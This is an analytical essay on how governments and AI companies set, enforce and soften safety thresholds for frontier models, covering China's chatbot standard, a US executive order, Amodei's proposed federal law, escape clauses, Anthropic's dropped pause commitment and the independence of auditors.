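Even a binding promise can be hard to enforce if the company wrote it loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with that much cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

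Regulators have had little time to settle such disputes. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. In November, Ziosi listed basic questions that California still had to answer, including which companies the law should cover and how much detail a framework needs.

### China's pass mark

China's government has gone further and set numerical thresholds itself. Its national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from a 2024 technical document, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration process that public chatbots must go through.

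The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert the state, terrorism, pornography, nine types of discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The company prepares three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
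|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, culture and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by avoiding politics.

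The samples are large enough for these pass marks. A model that gave acceptable answers 88% of the time would have at most about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 questions. The tests' weakness is that they combine all the risks into one score, so a model could fail every question about promoting terrorism and normally still pass both tests if it did well on everything else. A bank of 2,000 questions can include as few as 50 on that topic (2.5%), and a bank of 500 questions the model should refuse can include as few as 20 (4%).

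The standard also barely covers the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although some of the broader categories might cover a harmful answer about them. The tests check a model's answers to a set of questions, and a determined attacker would try many more questions. The limit on failed refusals, 1 in 20, is almost the same as the limit xAI set itself in 2025.

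Companies also helped set the limit. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, and each company writes its own questions. In a note to the English translation, CSET says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

### The American order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

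The US government has also tried to set a secret limit of its own. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they shared the model with other trusted partners.

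The length of that period was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form", but also describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

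Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The classified test was not due for another seven weeks, so the models are unlikely to have failed it. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Lawfare, a legal publication, later described the result as a licensing system in practice.

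Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that "nobody knows what the requirements are" for permission to release a model. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argued that even the administration did not know which safeguards would satisfy it, so it would refuse every request. Ball works for OpenAI, whose model the government had just restricted, though he wrote that he was not speaking for the company.

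Ball shared the government's concern about dangerous models but doubted that the government had the expertise to write a good standard. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, had hired a director with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. Much of CAISI's staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work during the crisis.

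He also argued that delay is unusually expensive in this industry, because a company earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, Anthropic's models were unavailable for about a tenth of it (19 days). Developers also learn how well their safeguards work partly by watching many people use a model, which they can't do while it is off the market.

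Classifying a test prevents developers from training models on its questions, and publishing the tasks might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold, the safeguards it wants and the length of any delay. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

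### A limit based on human performance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a limit for self-driving cars without specifying a number. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already use almost the same phrase to decide whether someone has driven carelessly, so judges have long experience of applying it.

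Testing whether a car meets the standard still takes a lot of driving. British roads see about 5 deaths for every billion vehicle miles. By the rule of three described earlier, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars do better than that. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to drive that far. A careful driver's death rate is presumably lower than the average, so showing that a car matches it would take even more miles. Regulators will have to rely partly on minor collisions, simulations and the company's account of how the system works.

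A human benchmark makes sense for some uses of AI. For example, a company could ask whether an AI agent with access to its computers causes damage less often than a careful engineer does. But an engineer's mistake usually affects one system, while a flaw in a widely used model can cause the same mistake in thousands of places at once. The benchmark also can't be used to decide how much a chatbot may assist a terrorist, because no careful and competent person gives that kind of assistance.

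### Amodei's proposal for a federal law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a possible American law that would combine several of these approaches. He rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the proposal appeared shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress.

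Amodei's five principles are:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents to the public.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of the essay, the authorities could block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
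- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
- **A waiting period.** A company could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend this.
- **Capability thresholds.** An agency would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and could block models that reached the level without meeting them.

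In its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, Anthropic had already proposed letting the government block the deployment of dangerous models, while warning against overly broad powers. Amodei now wanted this power to cover training and internal use too. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

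The last of the five principles differs from the Frontier Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in July. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would have to show that disaster was close, which might be impossible until very late. Under Amodei's plan, they would only have to show that a model had reached a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards.

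The waiting period is the most novel part. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without humans, and to give researchers time to study each new model before it helps build the next one.

Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop its next model with its existing tools, but could work twice as fast with its newest model. Without a waiting period, it would need 90 days. With a 90-day wait, it would do half the work with its existing tools in the first 90 days and the other half with the newest model in 45, for a total of 135 days. If the newest model made the work ten times faster, the company would need 18 days without the wait and 99 with it. The rule would therefore slow ordinary progress only moderately but would stop a developer from producing a new generation every few weeks.

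The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "significantly more capable". A developer might release a series of small improvements, each too minor to trigger the waiting period. Amodei expects narrow exceptions for safety and security research, like those in Anthropic's own 14-day wait. An agency would have to define both the threshold and the exceptions, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute the wording.

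### Objections to the plan

Critics have asked why the head of a leading AI company should design the industry's rules. Karpf raised this objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), pointing out that Anthropic was then winning the race it wanted to slow down. A law that freezes every company's position benefits the leader. Amodei answered in November that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, which is why he wants legislation. His answer doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but Congress can judge the proposal on its merits and change the parts that favour Anthropic.

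Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from a conservative site, argues that the likely outside auditors would not be independent because they are part of a movement that Anthropic and its associates helped to fund. Its evidence is mostly about personal and financial connections, and it gives no example of a biased audit. Still, few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked with or for the companies, so any licensing system would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

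The same article also criticizes the scope of draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress. It reports that the draft set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. If so, the law would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation used for the leading models, even though Amodei has said he wants rules aimed entirely or disproportionately at frontier companies. Better training methods might justify a lower threshold than California's, but someone would have to make that case.

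A law that binds only American companies could also help their Chinese competitors. Hot Air points to a Chinese model released in November that scored close to OpenAI's on one index. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter controls on chip exports to protect it. If he is wrong about the lead, a 60-day wait could let a Chinese competitor move ahead, and American regulators would have no power over it.

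Others say the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their proposal is a strict red line because no safeguards would make such a system legal. But a summary of it defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance. AI already does this at many tasks but not at others, so a court would need a much more precise test.

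Zvi supports most of the five principles but doubts they would have much effect. He does not see how a law could require a risk report that would be hard for an unwilling company to fake. The major developers already test their models before release, and a requirement to test achieves little unless a bad result has consequences. He also says that embedded evaluators have so far received less access than companies promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. The blocking powers partly address his doubts, provided the agency is willing to use them against a company that says its model is safe.

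The plan may not become law soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as requirements to protect model weights, have a better chance.

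### Legitimacy and expertise

A government has a better claim than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear. Voters can remove it, courts can review its decisions, and it does not lose sales when it delays a model. Britain's nuclear regulator could publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable and ask the public for comment, and people had reason to give its judgment more weight than a company's opinion of its own product.

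A limit set by a government is independent of the developer, but governments have interests of their own, and the limit is only as accountable as the government that sets it. China's standard treats harm to the "national image" as a safety risk, alongside terrorism. In the United States, the administration took Anthropic's models off the market and published no standard that would have let outsiders judge whether the decision was right.

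Regulators' lack of expertise is harder to fix. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing regulation. A principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", adapts easily to new technology but leaves companies unsure what to do. A specific rule, such as a required test, is clearer and easier to enforce, but it soon becomes outdated and encourages companies to meet its wording rather than its purpose. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, watching closely how companies comply, and adding rules as regulators learn more.

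The argument depends partly on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules from scratch. That seems plausible for AI. An official who could not have written OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability could still see that it is stricter than a competitor's, and ask the competitor to explain the difference. The EU's system comes closest to this approach, because companies propose their own tiers and the Commission can challenge them. SB 53 gives California the information to make such a comparison but no power to act on it.

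The approach fails if nobody at the regulator can follow the technical arguments. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues call for governments to build that capacity urgently, but the disruption at CAISI weakened it. Amodei wants to give CAISI the power to block models. With too few qualified staff, it would have to accept what companies told it or, as Ball feared, keep blocking models.

Legislators can take years to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the answer does not change with each new model. Test questions need updating far more often, which is why China's standard has companies revise theirs every month. A law could allow for both timescales by reserving the acceptable level of risk for elected politicians and leaving the tests to an agency. Such a law would also leave less to the discretion of whichever officials are in charge when a company wants to release a model.

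### Government limits against the four tests

| Limit | Fixed beforehand | Others can measure it | Tied to harm | Safe from change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in the EU and California | Yes | Yes, from the developer's records | Weakly | Yes |
| Developers' own limits under SB 53 | Yes | Depends on the wording | Depends on the company | No, though it must publish and justify changes |
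| Risk tiers under the EU Code | Yes | They should be measurable | Fairly closely, if the Commission insists | Partly, since the Commission can object |
| China's 90% pass mark | Yes | Yes, but companies write the questions | Closely for content, weakly for catastrophes | Yes |
| America's classified cyber test | Outsiders cannot tell | Only the government can | Probably closely, for cyberattacks | Yes |
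| Britain's standard for self-driving cars | Yes, in general terms | Slowly | Closely | Yes |

The main strength of government limits is that a company cannot change them by itself, as it could with every limit that developers set for themselves. DeepSeek cannot lower the 90% pass mark, for example, and a carmaker cannot redefine what counts as a careful driver. Amodei's plan would extend this protection to capability thresholds, which measure danger more directly than a count of operations does and which only companies have so far defined in any detail.

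A government can change its own limits, however, sometimes faster than a company would. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations ended when a new president withdrew the order that contained it, and Anthropic's models went off sale and came back within three weeks. A limit in a statute would be harder to change in this way, but also harder to correct if Congress chose the wrong number.

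## What makes a threshold soft or hard

A legal limit can constrain a company less in practice than a voluntary one. California law requires xAI to follow its own safety framework, but the framework leaves so much to xAI's judgment that it would be difficult to break. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day, though no law required it to.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements, from vague joint statements to treaties with their own courts, on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much power they give a third party to interpret the rule and settle disputes. An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were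 binding and very precise, but no court could rule on whether either side had broken them. xAI's 2025 limit on dishonesty was also precise, but it had no legal force and no outside judge, so xAI could make an exception for a model that failed.

Abbott and colleagues described how legal an agreement is and deliberately left aside whether anyone obeys it. For AI thresholds, it also matters how easily the developer can amend the limit, and whether people expect the consequence to happen when a model reaches it. A country cannot normally rewrite a treaty alone, but most AI developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever their boards agree.

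### Why expectations matter

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist economies overspent despite official budgets. A firm that made a loss could usually count on a subsidy, a tax concession or an easy loan, because the state did not want to close it. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. The rescues cost money, and the expectation of rescue did further damage, because managers who did not fear bankruptcy had little reason to control costs or turn down bad investments.

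A safety threshold can become soft in the same way. Suppose a developer expects its next model to cross a threshold, and preparing the safeguards in time would cost $50 million. If they are not ready, the company's policy requires a pause that would cost $200 million. Managers who are certain of the pause will pay for the safeguards. Under the same written policy, managers who see only a 20% chance of a pause will not, because the expected cost of being unprepared is then only $40 million.

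Kornai's firms at least needed someone else to rescue them. A developer that sets its own limit can rescue itself by changing the limit.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains why such rescues are hard to rule out. In one example, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need the dams. But once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build on the flood plain. The announcement fails even if the government is sincere and acts sensibly at every step. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today is not the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that governments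 would find difficult to change.

A developer that promises to pause has the same problem. The promise requires little of the developer while the dangerous model is years away, and it reassures the public and gives staff a deadline. Once the model exists, the company has paid for it and its rivals may be close behind. Pausing is then very expensive and, if the rivals carry on, may not make anyone safer. Employees and competitors can see this in advance.

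Limits set by governments can also be soft. A regulator might threaten to withdraw any model that fails a test, then hesitate once hospitals and banks depend on one that does. Carrying out a threat once makes the next one easier to believe. After the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, developers had good reason to think it might act again, although it had published no limit for them to stay within.

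### Escape clauses

A company can make a promise more believable by stating in advance when it will not apply. This escape clause helps most if it covers only situations where nobody expected the company to keep the promise anyway. A broader clause gives managers an argument for setting the promise aside whenever keeping it would hurt the business.

OpenAI introduced one in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

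- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its four conditions make it narrower than it first appears, and requiring OpenAI to acknowledge an adjustment would at least alert outsiders. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the last one sets a minimum only as high as the rival's safeguards, which could be very weak.

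A less conspicuous provision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may matter more. When the company's internal safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor they should consider is the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival is careless, OpenAI could therefore apply a lower standard in a routine release decision without formally adjusting its requirements or meeting the four conditions.

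Anthropic's policy has also taken competitors into account from the start, but in increasingly broad terms:

| Version | Situation | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent | Might loosen its own restrictions |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
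| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Would delay development and release as needed to contain the risk too |

The first clause covered something close to a wartime emergency. The second covered an ordinary competitor that was ahead and careless, which was much more likely. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that it could relax if competitors fell short. Under version 3.0, as GovAI explained, it begins with weaker requirements and adopts stricter ones if its lead or its competitors' conduct allows.

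Two of Anthropic's promises may seldom apply. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about each of them, so one secretive company could prevent it from applying.

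### How marginal risk loosens everyone's limits

These clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose two developers have equally capable models without safeguards, and criminals use them to carry out ten attacks a year. If one developer adds safeguards, the criminals switch to the other's model, and there are still ten attacks. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its lack of safeguards adds no risk, even though the two models together make all ten attacks possible.

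The same test can lead developers to remove safeguards that already work. Suppose both developers start with strong protections and one removes them. The other's protections no longer prevent any attacks, because criminals have an alternative, so a marginal-risk test allows it to remove them too. The first developer would then achieve nothing by restoring its protections alone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would limit this decline, but only at a level just above the weakest developer's.

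Companies that make this argument may be sincere. In the example, a developer that acts alone pays for safeguards that prevent no attacks. But the argument holds only if criminals can switch to another model. If a company's model is much more capable than anything else criminals can get, its safeguards still matter, whatever its rivals do. The developers with the best models, whose limits matter most, should therefore find the argument hardest to use.

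Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes it somewhat harder for the company to use marginal risk to justify going ahead. If Anthropic relies partly on that argument and judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can ordinarily approve the report. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must approve it. These steps would make the decision more visible and give more people a chance to object, but Anthropic would not need permission from a regulator.

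### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Before version 3.0, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready, the company would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the company could not protect them from theft. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest measures only rarely, but promised to prepare its staff for a possible pause.

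On 24 February 2026 it removed the language that implied it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. The new policy had four main parts:

- **Commitments that do not depend on competitors.** The most concrete was to maintain the AI Safety Level 3 protections that Anthropic already had.
- **Recommendations for the whole industry.** These included security strong enough to resist hackers backed by governments. Anthropic would promote the recommendations but would not commit to following them alone.
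- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a public list of safety goals, many with target dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic would publish an assessment of its models' risks and explain why it thought the benefits justified them. The reports would also cover models used only inside the company if they posed significant extra risks.

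Anthropic attributed the change to a combination of problems: ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, led the work on version 3.0. He reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He knew of no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause on its own, because in the political climate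 of the time he expected this to make the company look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky also thought the old policy discouraged honesty. If crossing a threshold could force the company to stop, its staff would be under constant pressure to argue that a model had not crossed it, or that weak safeguards met the requirement. He wanted the company to be able to report the risk accurately without triggering a penalty that nobody there thought sensible.

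Karnofsky's third argument, based on what the old policy had achieved, was that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The policy had led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He doubted that this would have happened without the policy. Security against governments, however, was so far out of reach that he thought the target distorted the company's planning.

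### Reactions to the change

GovAI's researchers initially disliked version 3.0, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause. They feared that the company had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious. They grew more positive after studying the Roadmap and Risk Reports, which they thought would make the company more transparent. Losing the commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and partly because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional.

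GovAI compared three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and introduced other measures, which GovAI's researchers preferred. They still thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports.

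People who had relied on the promise were angrier, and Zvi collected many of their complaints. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member used the same image to defend the change, preferring flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ruben Bloom, another critic, remembered employees assuring him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed, the scaling policy became the new reason to trust the company.

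Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic's staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate.

Much of the dispute concerned an old online exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such objections lazy. After the change, he maintained that he had only been describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would stay the same. Those are different claims, since the policy always included a procedure for amendments. But someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic would have cared a great deal about whether the conditions could change.

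Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the first version and many staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment but did not accept that it had made regulation less likely. Karnofsky replied that he had always written about escape clauses and had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky himself had been consistent. The commitment was in writing, but the evidence of what other employees said about its firmness comes largely from private conversations, so outsiders cannot easily determine how many people based decisions on those assurances.

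The episode also helps show how hard the old commitment was to amend. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, so it took about a year. That is considerable friction for a voluntary policy, but no outside body had to agree. The main penalty was the public reaction, and Zvi pointed out that the prospect of people getting angry was what enforced the commitment. Karnofsky would prefer people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that loosening a commitment is bad. If everyone did so, a company would face little penalty for breaking any promise that it could plausibly call a mistake.

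The old rule would soon have become burdensome. The version in force until February 2026 required, at a minimum, security against theft by governments for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which descends from the earlier one but has been redefined, so the two may not match exactly. Under the old rule, Anthropic would probably have needed to have that security in place, hold back its models or invoke the escape clause. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts that people will abandon a promise when keeping it is about to become burdensome, and Anthropic abandoned this one about nine months before it reported reaching the threshold.

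### Whether an honest soft target is better

Karnofsky and GovAI both defend the change, arguing that a soft target is better than a hard one that a company will not keep. Anthropic's record since February gives this some support. By early April it had launched several unconventional research projects on security, as its Roadmap required. In October it met another goal nearly three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, then compared the results with those of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws.

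Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed, so the goal was not trivial. But the company chose the goal, set the date and judged the result. It also chose the goal partly for being achievable, so its success is little evidence of what it would do if a target required it to delay a product.

Anthropic's decisions in November are better evidence because they were costly. Nine months after giving up the commitment to pause, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, and postponed the training of its next one. Its policy did not require this. In April, Anthropic had clarified only that it remained free to pause, and by July it was promising to "strongly consider" a pause even in situations its commitments did not cover. Zvi had written that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant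 cost, though a six-week delay may not be long enough to count.

A company can stop without a rule requiring it to, but nobody else can count on it to. In October, a competitor willing to slow down if Anthropic did could not have known that Anthropic was about to do so. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends entirely on what the company believes, so an outsider could hardly show that Anthropic had broken it.

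A soft target also doesn't make clear when to act. Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and never sets off an alarm. Risk reports might document every step of the rise without anyone being required to respond.

A company can make a smaller promise and keep it, rather than choosing between an honest aspiration and a promise that is bound to fail. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is short enough that people can reasonably expect the company to go through with it. Competitors can rely more on a modest limit like this than on a drastic one that everyone expects the company to abandon.

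Karnofsky also argues mainly against one company binding itself alone. A pause would hurt Anthropic less if its competitors had to pause too, and it would be more likely to reduce the danger. So GovAI concluded that a company with this view should push harder for regulation, as Amodei has since done. But a law would not remove the temptation to underreport a model's abilities, because a developer would still lose money if its model crossed a threshold.

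### Six thresholds compared

Anthropic's most durable voluntary rule requires AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for models that might help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. The company has kept these safeguards in place since May 2025, and version 3.0 of its policy made them independent of what competitors do. The rule has held better for filters than for security, where Anthropic relaxed the standard just before applying it. Karnofsky reported that when staff propose weakening a filter, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. The prospect of embarrassment seems to deter such changes somewhat, as a fine would. But Anthropic has also described the burden of these safeguards as reasonable, so the rule has not faced the kind of pressure that led the company to drop its commitment to pause.

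California's SB 53 has legal force, unlike Anthropic's rule, but its thresholds are soft in practice because developers write them and can rewrite them. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties.

| Threshold | Legally binding | Precise | Third party judges it | Hard for the developer to amend | People can expect the consequence |
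|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation: catastrophic failures below one in a billion per flight-hour | The underlying rule is, but the number is guidance | Yes | Yes, the regulator | Yes | Yes, the regulator can refuse to certify the aircraft |
| China: 90% of a chatbot's answers free of listed risks | Formally a recommendation, but it supports compulsory registration | Yes | Partly, since companies write the questions | Yes | Unclear |
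| California: developers must follow their own limits | Yes | Depends on the company's wording | Yes, the courts | No | Doubtful, since fines are small and the law is largely untested |
| OpenAI: Critical cyber capability | No | Yes for the capability, no for the safeguards | No | No | Fairly likely, since OpenAI restricted work on Astra |
| Anthropic: Level 3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons | No | Partly | No | No | Yes, since Anthropic has applied them since May 2025 |
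| Anthropic: commitment to pause, until February 2026 | No | Partly | No | Somewhat, since the change took a year | Disputed even before Anthropic dropped it |

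## Who decides whether a threshold has been crossed

When a company tests its own model, it can control whether the model is found to have crossed a limit, even if a government set that limit and the company can't change it. The company's staff choose the questions, decide how hard to try to elicit the behavior being tested, and judge the borderline answers.

China's chatbot standard sets numerical pass marks but still leaves this kind of leeway. A model that would refuse 94% of dangerous questions in the long run, when the standard requires 95%, has about a 28% chance of passing on a single sample of 300 questions. If the company draws five samples and reports only the best one, it raises that chance to about 80% without changing the pass mark or falsifying a score.

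With a capability threshold, the company benefits from a low score. Testers who stop early or give the model poor tools will underestimate how dangerous it is. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to bring it out.

### Five arrangements for judging

| Arrangement | Who does the testing | Who controls publication | Example in AI |
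|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer | The developer | Anthropic's finding on Claude Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons |
| Self-assessment with outside review | The developer, while an outsider checks its reasoning | Both, since the developer can usually redact | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Auditor that the developer chooses and pays | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The auditors due under the White House Accord |
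| Accredited auditor | An auditor with a licence from a public or industry body | Depends on the terms of the licence | The licensed testers in Amodei's proposed law |
| Government tester | A public agency | Mainly the agency | Britain's AI Security Institute |

Self-assessment is quick, and the people who do it know the model best, but their employer loses money if the model fails the assessment. An outside reviewer has less at stake but usually starts from evidence the company selected, and may not be able to repeat the tests.

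An auditor can take its own measurements, but if the company chooses and pays the auditor, one that reports a violation may lose the client. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire an environmental auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they compared the auditors' readings with independent ones. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, but the true figure was about 59%.

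The researchers and the state regulator then tried a different system at randomly chosen plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and remeasured some of the chimneys. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Gujarat had also required auditors to be certified under the old system, so certification alone had not made them honest. An AI licensing scheme that lets developers choose among approved auditors could have the same weakness.

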